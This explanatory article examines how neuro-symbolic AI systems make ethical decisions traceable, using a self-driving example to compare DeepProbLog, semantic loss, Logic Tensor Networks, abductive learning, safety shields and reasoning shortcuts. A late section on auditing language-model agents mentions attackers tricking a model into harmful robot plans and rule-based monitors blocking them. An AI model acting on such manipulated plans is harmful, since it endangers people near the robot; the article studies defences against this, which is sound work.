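# Interpretable and traceable ethical decisions in neuro-symbolic AI

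## Systems that combine neural networks with written rules

A neuro-symbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The network turns raw input, such as a camera image or a message, into a few named facts. The rules, which people can read and edit, then determine what to do about those facts. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines act in morally acceptable ways, adopted this combination because a person can in principle see how a decision was reached by reading its trace, the record of the facts, rules and inference steps that led to it.

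### Networks, symbols and solvers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer. This method suits tasks that people perform easily but cannot describe. For example, no engineer can write out how to recognise a pedestrian who is in rain or half hidden behind a van from pixels alone, but a network trained on enough street scenes can learn to do it.

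A neural network's decisions are hard to explain because what it has learned is spread across its parameters. An engineer can print every parameter and still not know why the network made a car it controls brake. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) describes how this affects moral decisions. When one network both pursues a goal and observes moral limits, the two blend into a single function, so someone who objects to the outcome has no premise to dispute. The paper also cites Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, which predicted moral verdicts with high accuracy but was systematically biased.

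Unlike neural networks, symbolic programs apply written rules to symbols. A symbol is a name that a program can store and compare, such as "red light". A rule connects symbols, as in "if there is a red light, stop". Statements entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever they are all true, so the rule and the fact "there is a red light" together entail "stop". They still entail it if a premise is false, for example if the red light was really a shop sign. A proof sets out the steps from premises to conclusion, each applying an accepted pattern of inference. The proof of "stop" has one step. A solver is a program that derives what follows from formal statements, so given the rule and the fact, it returns "stop". Theorem provers, which construct or check proofs, are one kind of solver.

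Much of the early work on machine ethics used logic programming, in which the whole program is a list of such rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, set out the parts. Every rule has a head, which is the conclusion, and a body, which lists the conditions. A rule with no body is a plain fact. A rule with no head is a constraint, and it forbids its conditions from all holding at once. The same researchers had earlier written a small ethical rule for a customer-service chatbot, in Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*:

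unethical(V) ← not_correct(V), answer(V)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that if V is an answer and V is not correct, then V is unethical. A person with no training in logic can learn to read this rule and say what is wrong with it within a few minutes.

### The driving case

The example that researchers use most readily to show the two halves working together comes from driving. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take it from a dataset of dashcam images called BDD-OIA and simplify it. The system has to decide whether the car may proceed or must stop. It contains a vocabulary of three concepts, a concept being a named, human-readable property that the network predicts from raw input: "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian". The neural part that predicts them is the concept extractor. The part that derives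 the decision from them is the rule layer, and here it holds one rule:

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

The sign ∨ means "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The car must stop if it faces a pedestrian, a red light or both, and may proceed otherwise. The rule does not include "green light".

Suppose the extractor assigns one image a probability of 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The rule layer will then most likely conclude that the car must stop, though how it turns probabilities into a firm decision depends on the design. The trace has only three steps: there is a red light; the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light; therefore the car must stop.

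The choice of concepts matters here as much as the logic. A logical account of the same decision could be perfectly precise but written in terms of pixel values. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* argues that such explanations risk being too complicated to be useful, and that the logic should instead use objects, shapes and colours, as people do in their own explanations.

Traces from more realistic systems are longer. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) presents a driving system's answer to one scene in two forms. The bare form is a list of ten coordinate pairs, one for each half second of the next five seconds. A reader can tell from them only that the car slows to a near halt about ten and a half metres ahead. The form with reasoning first describes the scene, with 37 objects in range, one red light on the route and a current speed of 4.3 metres per second. It then goes through the plan.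 At the first step, the light is 11.6 metres away, the car needs a gap of 12.9 metres, and it should brake gently, at 0.28 metres per second squared. Two seconds later, the braking has risen to 1.66 metres per second squared. The closing summary gives the red light as the reason, which a reader could not learn from the coordinates alone.

### From hand-written morals to hybrids

Early work in machine ethics used largely symbolic methods, and Dyoub and colleagues trace its history in their 2020 paper. In 2006, Thomas Powers asked whether a machine could apply Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He considered which logics might work, including deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission, but he did not implement a system.

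Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello worked through a hospital case in which two software agents are in charge of two patients, one on life support and the other in need of very costly pain medication. The agents could end the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and could delay the second patient's medication to save hospital resources. The researchers formalized several ethical codes, from a harsh utilitarian code under which the agents do both to a benevolent one under which they do neither. They queried each code with a theorem prover to decide which should govern the agents. If the automated reasoning failed, the agents were to stop and ask a human.

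Other projects were closer to working advisers. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia encoded rules about lying, including Kant's position and Benjamin Constant's objection to it, as a logic program. MedEthEx, which advises on biomedical dilemmas, assigns a weight to each of several duties, adds up how far each possible action satisfies them, and recommends the action with the highest total. A related system, EthEl, applies similar duties to reminding elderly patients to take their medication.

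Dyoub and colleagues regard logic as a natural medium for interpretable ethical decisions. Ethicists already state their theories as principles, and the conditions in a rule's body give the reason for the conclusion in its head. For example, a rule can show that an answer was unethical because it was incorrect. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, but only about 35 per cent of the machines explained their output. More than half had either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios.

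Only 27 per cent of the machines in the survey processed their input automatically. For the rest, somebody had to prepare the case by hand, often as a set of logical statements. This limitation helps explain the later turn to hybrids, because a program that can reason correctly about whether to stop for a pedestrian is of little use in a car if it can't detect the pedestrian itself.

Hand-written rules are also incomplete. A company's code of conduct calls for honesty and empathy, but no expert can spell out in advance what these require in every conversation. In their chatbot project, Dyoub and colleagues therefore had the program learn the missing rules from labelled examples. A trainer enters a sales answer, "healthy way to lose weight", with the facts that it is an answer and that no evidence supports it, and labels it unethical. The program first infers that every answer is unethical.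 The trainer then enters an answer that evidence does support, labelled acceptable, and the program narrows this to a readable rule: an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence. The program needed only two examples to learn the rule, but the trainer had to tell it that the evidence was missing, and most of the work in judging an answer is finding out whether evidence supports it.

In hybrid systems, a neural network takes the trainer's place. In *NAEL* (2025), a proposed architecture for ethical reasoning, deep networks process the sensor data and infer the context, and a symbolic layer rules out any action that violates the ethical principles or is too likely to violate them. Jahn and colleagues divide the work differently in GRACE. One module works out by explicit reasoning which kinds of action are morally permissible, a second contains the original AI agent and picks the most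 effective action among those, and a third blocks any impermissible action that gets through. They argue for this design because rules written entirely in advance are easy to read but rigid, while learned behaviour can adapt but the reasons for it are hard to see. Small proof-of-concept versions of GRACE exist, but the researchers have not yet measured how much GRACE reduces the agent's performance or how reliably it holds the agent to its norms.

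### Explanation and justification

People who ask why a system made a decision may want an explanation, which gives the decision's cause, or a justification, which gives the reasons in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His false belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. In another example, a government taxes sugary drinks. There is a good reason for the tax, because it will help to reduce child obesity, but the government's actual reason may be that some of its members own shares in a company selling low-sugar drinks.

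Automated decisions show the same gap. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, use the example of a bank whose model scores loan applicants by their risk of default and refuses anyone above a threshold. One applicant has a low income, two recent defaults and a stable job. A common technique for dividing a score among its inputs starts at 0.4, adds 0.2 for the income and 0.3 for the defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. The total is 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. This breakdown shows the applicant what drove the score, but even a more detailed one couldn't establish whether a low income ought to count against someone who needs a loan.

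Tajouri and colleagues interpret European law as requiring explanation but not justification. The General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to explanation but does not define the term. The AI Act refers to accountability, which is close to justification in legal theory, but it does not explicitly require anyone to justify a decision.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why an algorithm's decision is correct, and that this serves them better than transparency about how the algorithm works. Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, had earlier outlined a system of this kind, in which an opaque network proposes an action and a separate symbolic layer searches for legal and moral reasons to support it. They compare this to human conduct, where people often act on intuition and find their reasons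 afterwards, and society overlooks the original motive if the act and the reasons both meet its standards.

This is a serious position, and it may be enough for judging a single act, but it is less useful for predicting the next one. The ministers with shares can publish an excellent and entirely true case for the sugar tax without helping anyone predict how they will vote when children's health and the share price conflict. A machine that attaches good reasons to decisions it reached on other grounds has the same defect, and anyone who wants to correct it does not know what to change. An explanation alone is also insufficient because, as with Othello, one can know exactly what produced a decision and have no grounds for accepting it. For an ethical choice, people need both good reasons and an explanation, and the two must be connected.

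A rule layer could connect a system's computation to the moral reasons for its decision. The rule "If there is a pedestrian, stop" can be both a step in the computation and a moral reason, because a person in the road is a fact that counts in favour of stopping. Jahn and colleagues build their rules from reasons in this sense, so the same text states both the inference and the justification. Whether the two really coincide in a given case depends on four things that a person checking the decision would want to know.

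1. Did the system read the situation rightly? Logic cannot help here, since "stop" follows from a mistaken "red light" just as well as from a true one. The mistake may also be systematic. Marconato and colleagues warn that a network trained only to make correct driving decisions can end up with a "red light" concept that fires for pedestrians too. A formal guarantee that the car always stops for pedestrians then covers only whatever the network happens to label "pedestrian".

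2. Did the decision follow from the rules? A solver can answer this one, and with a single rule so can anybody with a pencil.

3. Do the rules express what people meant? The driving rule makes no mention of a cyclist lying in the road, so it lets the car proceed. Jahn and colleagues give a graver case, an AI therapist with a rule to protect sensitive data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the system protects it and does nothing, until a human overseer supplies the missing rule that foreseeable harm must be reported. Every inference was correct. As Tolmeijer and colleagues note, a proof of good behaviour presupposes a correct and widely accepted specification, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that no ethical theory has wide enough acceptance to provide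 one ready-made.

4. Is the account on display the one that produced the decision? Many explanations of neural networks come from a second, simpler model built afterwards to imitate the first, and Dyoub and colleagues caution that such imitations are often not faithful to the original. A step-by-step trace invites more confidence, but the same check applies to it. The lines about the red light in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* read like the causes of the braking. To know that they are, somebody has to establish that the planned path depends on them, and that with a different distance to the light, or no light at all, the car would have driven differently.

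## How the written rules enter the decision

Two driving systems can have the same concepts, written rule and accuracy, while only one of them uses the rule when it brakes. In the other, engineers may have used the rule to train the network and then removed it. Rerunning each finished system on the same image without the rule distinguishes them. If the rule takes part in the decision, the system will decide differently or be unable to decide. If the rule was used only in training, the decision won't change, and any explanation that cites the rule describes the network's training, not this decision.

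Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) made a similar distinction in *Neurosymbolic AI*, an overview of the field. Some methods compress written knowledge into a network's numbers, while others turn the network's output into symbols and reason over those. Sheth et al. rated compression low for explainability because users can no longer read the knowledge. People call both kinds of system "neuro-symbolic", so a reader cannot tell from the name alone whether a trace exists.

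### Adding up the possible scenes

A probabilistic predictor keeps the network's uncertainty and carries it through the rules to the decision. Marconato and colleagues give the general formula:

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] · p(c | x)

Here x is the image, y is a label such as "stop", K is the set of rules, and c is one combination of concept values, such as "red light, no pedestrian". The term 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] equals 1 if c and y together satisfy the rules, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all combinations consistent with the label. Z rescales the results so that the label probabilities total 1.

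In the driving case the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label that satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | proceed |

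The probabilities of the three combinations that require stopping add up to 0.92. This equals 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, since the car may proceed only if both hazards are absent. Each combination fits exactly one label, so Z is 1. "Green light" does not affect the result because the rule does not contain it.

The same table also gives the probability of each fact given the conclusion. Given that the car ought to stop, the probability that there was a red light is 0.9 / 0.92, or 0.98, and the probability that there was a pedestrian is 0.2 / 0.92, or 0.22.

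The best-known system of this kind is *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), a programming language built on an older one called ProbLog. In ProbLog, every fact can have a probability. The standard example is a house alarm that goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). A neighbour, Mary, hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she does. The probability that she calls is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.14. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network.

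To answer the query "stop", DeepProbLog goes through four steps:

1. It collects the facts and rules on which the query depends, and runs the network on the image whenever it reaches a neural predicate.
2. It rewrites them as a single formula: stop ⇔ (red light ∨ pedestrian).
3. It compiles the formula into a diagram whose branches do not overlap. One branch is "red light", and the other is "no red light, but a pedestrian". This step matters because the number of combinations doubles with every added concept.
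4. It works through the diagram from the bottom, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". The result is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

A full trace of this decision contains the probability of each concept, the rule, the three combinations that support stopping, the weight of each combination, and the sum of those weights. The short trace "there is a red light, so the car must stop" accounts for only 0.72 of the 0.92 total if it means a red light and no pedestrian. Someone investigating a near miss would want the rest, including the one-in-five chance that a person was in the road.

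The trace starts from the concept probabilities, so it doesn't show what in the image produced the 0.9. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the neural predicate as an interface at which the logic and the network are black boxes to each other.

The formula guarantees obedience only in the sense that a label gets a probability of exactly zero if it breaks the rules under every combination the network considers possible. Suppose there is no traffic light on the road, so "red light" has probability 0, and "pedestrian" still has 0.2. "Stop" then gets 0.2 and "proceed" gets 0.8, so a predictor that returns the most likely label drives on. This breaks no rule, because the rule covers what to do if there is a pedestrian, not what to do if there may be one. How large a risk of hitting somebody should make a car brake is a moral question. Here the engineers answered it by choosing to return the most likely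 label, and that choice does not appear in the rules. They could have made the car stop whenever the probability of "stop" exceeds 0.01. Whichever threshold they choose belongs in the trace as much as the rule does.

The written rule also omits the assumption that the two hazards are independent. The probability of at least one hazard would be 0.9 if pedestrians crossed only at red lights, and 1 if the hazards overlapped as little as their probabilities allow. The car stops either way in this scene, but in a closer case the assumption could determine whether it stops.

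Because the sum changes smoothly with the network's output, the final labels alone are enough to train the whole system. Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network has to learn to recognise heads, but the training examples record only wins and losses. At one point the network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, which makes the probability of winning 0.96. The program then calculates how sensitive the probability of winning is to each coin's probability of heads, 0.4 for the first and 0.05 for the second, and training passes these values back to the network.

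In the driving case, the corresponding sensitivities are 0.8 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian". An image labelled "stop" therefore sends a signal eight times as strong to the red-light output as to the pedestrian output, even if the image shows a pedestrian and no light. This is one way a concept can come to represent something other than what it is named after.

### A penalty during training

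Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, put almost the same sum to a different use. A loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Semantic loss measures how far the output is from satisfying a rule:

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} [ Π_{x_i true} p_i × Π_{x_i false} (1 − p_i) ]

The rule is α, the network's probabilities are p, and x runs through every assignment of true and false that satisfies the rule. If we draw each output at random with the probability the network gives it, the sum is the chance that the result satisfies the rule. The loss is zero when the result is certain to satisfy it.

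In a driving system of this kind, the network outputs "stop" directly, alongside the concepts. Suppose it gives "red light" 0.9, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "stop" 0.6. The rule holds if there is a hazard and the car stops, or if there is no hazard and it proceeds, so the sum is 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.584 and the loss is about 0.54. If "stop" rises to 0.95, the sum rises to 0.878 and the loss falls to 0.13. Engineers multiply this loss by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss, and training gradually brings the network's outputs into agreement with the rule.

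Once training ends, the rule has no further role. The network maps an image straight to its outputs, and as Marconato and colleagues note, engineers can discard the compiled rule to save memory. When the car brakes, "red light" and "stop" are separate outputs. Training made them agree, but the network did not derive one from the other. If an engineer forced the "red light" and "pedestrian" outputs to zero, the "stop" output would not change. A screen that displayed "stopping because of a red light" might be right about the light, but the system did not apply the rule to produce the "stop" output.

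Training with semantic loss does not guarantee that a network will follow a rule either, though it can make violations much less common. Xu and colleagues measured this on two tasks. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing, and the rule required its output to form an unbroken path. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7 to 70 per cent. In the other, a network predicted how people would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the share of answers that formed a proper ranking rose from 3 to 55 per cent. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult rules and simple networks, so these figures do not indicate how often a modern driving system would fail.

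Semantic loss is still useful because it adds no computation to each decision and helps when labelled data is scarce. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78 to 98 per cent, because the network could also learn from unlabelled images. Marconato and colleagues report that semantic loss and probabilistic predictors have the same effect on the concept extractor if training reaches its optimum. A developer who gives up the rule layer may therefore get equally good perception, but people can check less of the decision afterwards.

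### Degrees of truth

Semantic loss works only with propositional logic, where each statement is about a fixed item, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out. DeepProbLog can handle rules with variables, such as "stop for every pedestrian". So can the framework that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe, but it replaces probabilities with fuzzy logic, in which statements are true to a degree between 0 and 1. Their usual operators follow the product rule:

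- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab
- if a then b = 1 − a + ab

With the driving numbers, "red light or pedestrian" is true to degree 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, which matches the probability above, but not every formula matches. "Red light and red light" is logically equivalent to "red light", and a probabilistic predictor gives both 0.9. Under the product rule, the repeated version scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is always the same for equivalent rules. In a fuzzy system, however, a committee that reworded its rules without changing their meaning could change how the system trains.

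Badreddine and colleagues give a less artificial example, restated here in terms of driving. Suppose there are three scenes, the first without a pedestrian and the other two with one, and "the car stops" is true to degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The rule could be written as "in every scene, if there is a pedestrian, the car stops". The first scene then scores 1 because its condition is false, and the average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.83. The rule could also be written as "in every scene with a pedestrian, the car stops", which averages only the two relevant scenes and gives 0.75. Classical logic treats the two versions as equivalent, but the gap between their scores widens as scenes without pedestrians are added. With 98 empty roads and the same two pedestrian scenes, the first version scores 0.995 and the second still scores 0.75. An auditor who saw only the first figure would think the car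 almost always followed the rule.

The strength of the word "every" is also adjustable. Badreddine and colleagues calculate the truth of an "every" rule from an average of the errors, using an exponent, p, that the engineer chooses. Suppose a car stops fully for nine pedestrians and not at all for the tenth. With p = 1, the rule "the car stops for every pedestrian" is true to degree 0.9. With p = 2 the degree is 0.68, and as p grows it approaches 0, the score of the worst case. The researchers note that a low p makes "every" mean something closer to "some". For a rule about people's lives, choosing p is a substantial ethical decision, but p is set in the code and doesn't appear in the written rule.

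Whether a Logic Tensor Network leaves a trace depends on how its engineers use it. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes the network's learning as optimisation under logical constraints relaxed into a loss function, and a plain classifier uses the rules only for this training. Marconato and colleagues describe a version that also uses the rules when it decides. It takes the most probable combination of concepts, here a red light and no pedestrian, and chooses the label that best satisfies the rules. This version leaves a trace, but it can still break a rule. If a second rule states that a light is never red and green at once, and the extractor assigns both colours a high probability, the chosen combination violates that rule whether the label is "stop" or "proceed".

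Users can also query a trained network of this type with a formula, such as "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops", to get the formula's degree of truth across a set of new images. This is useful for checking overall behaviour, but it does not explain any single decision.

### Working backwards from the label

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the facts that would explain it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) was inspired by Charles Bowditch, who deciphered Mayan numerals written as the heads of gods. Bowditch guessed what number each head stood for, calculated the dates those numbers implied, and compared them with the dates on the same tablet. When they disagreed, he changed a doubtful reading to another number whose head looked similar, and tried again.

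Abductive learning trains a concept extractor in the same way. If an image is labeled "stop" but the extractor finds neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the rule layer derives "proceed", which contradicts the label. The rule layer then searches for the smallest change to the concepts that would yield "stop", and the extractor trains on the changed concepts as if they were correct. The cycle repeats until the extractor converges. Because the logic never has to become a smooth function, the rules keep their exact meaning and avoid the oddities of fuzzy truth.

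The weak point is choosing which concept to change. Adding either a red light or a pedestrian would explain the label, and each changes just one concept. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that a wrong choice teaches the network an error, which later rounds can reinforce. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies which explanation training tends towards when the rules allow several.

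In the form that Marconato and colleagues describe, the finished system first selects a definite set of concepts and then applies the rules to them. Its trace is the cleanest of any design so far because it shows only the red light, the rule and the conclusion, without probabilities. However, the system discards its uncertainty about the concepts before it starts reasoning. Suppose that on a foggy evening "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a probability of 0.4. The most likely combination is that neither is present, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the system proceeds. A probabilistic predictor with the same extractor and the same rule assigns "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so it stops. Both systems obey the rule and can show valid reasoning, but the clean trace, "no red light, no pedestrian, therefore proceed", looks more certain than the evidence behind it. An auditor should therefore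 ask for the discarded probabilities.

Dai and colleagues, by contrast, trained the original system to judge whether handwritten equations were correct. Its logical layer passed a set of values, which recorded how the equation fared under various hypotheses, to a further neural network, which made the final judgement. They did this so that the system could tolerate noise and mistakes. The rules took part in every decision, but a trace of them would have left out the neural network's final step.

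### Blocking a proposed action

A self-driving car must choose one action after another as its surroundings respond. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a rule layer, called a shield, that restricts the policy. In the paper's example of a car, the shield enforces rules such as never jumping a red light, while the policy learns to drive smoothly and to suit the passenger's preferences. The third module of GRACE, which blocks impermissible actions, works similarly.

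A program computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The specification uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The program treats safety as a game in which the environment and the system take turns, and the system loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The shield forbids any action that would let the environment force a loss. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge, because at the edge no action can keep it from going over.

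Engineers can place the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. In both positions it interferes only with actions that could endanger safety. The safety guarantee holds from the start of training, however the policy works inside, but it depends on the specification and the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that pedestrians run, the shield may permit a speed at which the car can't stop for a running child.

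Newer tools reduce the work of building that model. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a small simulated world into a readable model with a single command, and a program then computes the shield once, before training. In one test world, an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava, and the user sets a threshold for how much risk the shield allows. Users don't have to write or read the model, which is convenient in a simulation. On a real road, somebody should read it, because it would contain the dangerous assumptions.

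A shield's log can explain an intervention well by recording that the policy proposed to proceed, that this would have broken the red-light rule, and that the shield substituted braking. The test from the start of the section confirms that this is why the car braked, because without the rule it would have driven on. But the log doesn't explain why the policy proposed to run the light, or how it chose among permitted actions. If the car passes a cyclist closely but within the rules, the log shows only that the shield allowed it. A better-trained policy proposes fewer unsafe actions and triggers fewer interventions, so the log explains less of the car's behaviour. The log of a shield placed before the policy explains even less, because the shield removes unsafe options before the policy can propose them.

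A shield that plans ahead may block an action that breaks no rule yet, such as a car accelerating 200 metres from a cliff. To understand the record of that decision, a reader needs both the rule and the sequence of events the shield was meant to prevent.

Classic shields need definite facts about the current situation, which a camera can't always supply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) therefore uses a ProbLog program to compute how likely each action is to be safe, with facts that can come from a neural network. The shield then adjusts the policy:

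π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and π⁺ is the probability after shielding. The divisor is the probability that the unshielded policy acts safely. In the driving case, proceeding is safe with probability 0.08. Suppose that stopping is always safe, and that the unshielded policy proceeds with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3. The divisor is then 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.356, so shielding lowers the probability of proceeding to 0.056 / 0.356, or about 0.16. The car would still drive on roughly one time in six, even though there is a 0.92 probability that the rule requires it to stop.

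The word "shield" covers both a rule layer that blocks an action outright and one that only makes it less likely. Probabilistic shields are designed to do the latter. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that they make unsafe actions rarer in proportion to their risk without ruling them out, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore. That freedom is valuable in a simulator but hard to defend at a pedestrian crossing. Probabilistic shields also tend to evaluate only the next action because encoding several future steps exactly in the logic program can be cumbersome, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026).

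### Newer designs

Shields have since been adapted for agents that run on language models. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that treat the model's proposals as untrusted and check each one against written rules before acting on it. AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents. RoboGuard checks the plans of robots controlled by a language model. When attackers tried to trick the model into harmful plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92 to 2.5 per cent. Like a shield's log, records of these checks can show why an action was blocked, but not why the model proposed it.

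Guo and colleagues also rate five design families as low, medium or high on verification, traceability and correction. DeepProbLog and the related language Scallop score high on traceability because they build a proof for each answer. Logic Tensor Networks score medium because their reasoning is spread over many degrees of truth. The ratings for correction depend on where the rules are. If an engineer edits a rule in DeepProbLog, the next decision will use it, but editing a rule that was used only in training has no effect until the engineer retrains the network.

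The verification ratings for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are less convincing. Both get "medium", but for different weaknesses. DeepProbLog's facts are only probable, so it can apply a rule correctly to a scene it has misread. Logic Tensor Networks use penalties that make rule-following more likely but don't guarantee it, so a system can break a rule even when it has read the scene correctly.

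The highest rating for verification goes to systems in which a solver makes the decision and a network only suggests where to search. In AlphaGeometry, a language model proposes extra lines for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine tries to prove the result. Guo and colleagues observe that the network can fail to find an answer but cannot introduce an error into the answer. That holds because a geometry problem is already stated in symbols. For an ethical decision about a street or a patient, a network or a person has to supply the symbolic premises, and the proof does not cover that step.

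The table compares what each design offers someone checking a decision. "Obedience" means following the rules given the concepts the network predicted, whether or not those predictions are correct.

| Design | Is obedience guaranteed? | Is there a trace of the decision? | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic predictor (DeepProbLog) | Yes, a label inconsistent with every possible combination gets probability zero | Yes, with the weight of each combination | Why the network gave each concept its probability |
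| Semantic loss | No | No, the rules act only in training | The whole path from image to decision |
| Logic Tensor Network, rules used only in training | No | No | The whole path from image to decision |
| Logic Tensor Network, rules used to choose the label | No, the predicted concepts may already break a rule | Yes, in degrees of truth | The concepts, and the effect of wording and settings on the scores |
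| Abductive learning, rules applied to the final concepts | Yes | Yes, in definite steps | The concepts, and the uncertainty discarded before reasoning |
| Shield that blocks actions | Yes, if the model of the environment is sound | Only of what it blocked or replaced | Why the policy proposed an action or preferred one safe action to another |
| Probabilistic logic shield | No, unsafe actions become rarer | Of how it reweighted each action | The policy's preferences and the probabilities of the facts |
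| Solver guided by a network (AlphaGeometry) | Yes | Yes, a full proof | Why the network suggested a step, and where the premises came from |

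## When a concept does not mean what its name says

A trace that cites a red light is useful only if the concept "red light" fires for red lights. A concept's grounding is the link between its name and the things in the world that make it fire. Engineers choose the name when they write the rules, but the network learns the grounding in training. The training examples usually record only the correct decision, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Training on decisions alone does not force the grounding to match the name.

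A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system makes correct decisions that obey its rules even though its concepts are wrongly grounded. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the driving case. Suppose the system detects "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never detects "pedestrian". The rule requires the car to stop for either, so it still stops exactly when it should. A correctly grounded system would make the same decisions, so decision accuracy cannot distinguish the two, even on a million new images.

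Suppose a woman steps onto a road with no traffic lights. The car stops, and the trace lists a red light as the reason. The decision is right and the inference is valid. The trace also records the computation accurately, because the output named "red light" did make the car stop. But a regulator who read thousands of such traces would wrongly conclude that the car had stopped at many red lights and had never encountered a pedestrian.

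Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that shortcuts do no harm if the only aim is accurate decisions that obey the rules. That holds only while the rules stay the same. In their example, an autonomous ambulance reuses the car's concepts with an extra rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When the ambulance approaches a pedestrian, the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the rule lets it drive on.

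### Counting the shortcuts in the driving case

With only a few concepts, we can count the possible shortcuts by hand. The driving rule doesn't mention "green light", so we can leave it out at first, which leaves four kinds of scene. A mapping specifies which concepts the network predicts for each kind of scene, and it is deterministic if scenes of the same kind always get the same prediction.

| True scene | Right decision | Predictions that lead to this decision |
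|---|---|---|
| No hazard | proceed | no hazard |
| Red light only | stop | red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Both | stop | red light only, pedestrian only, or both |

The prediction for one kind of scene does not restrict the prediction for another, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give perfect decisions. One is the intended mapping, which describes every scene correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The 2023 paper gives the general formula:

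N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here g is a true scene, α is a mapping from true to predicted concepts, and β is the rule layer. The term in brackets equals 1 if the mapping leads to the right decision for every kind of scene in the training data, and 0 otherwise.

Under its rule, the ambulance will drive at a pedestrian if the network describes a scene with a pedestrian as "red light only". A safe mapping must therefore use one of the other two descriptions for "pedestrian only" and for "both", so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 27 mappings are safe and 15 are dangerous. Eight of the safe mappings have the milder fault of reporting a pedestrian when there is only a red light, so the ambulance waits unnecessarily.

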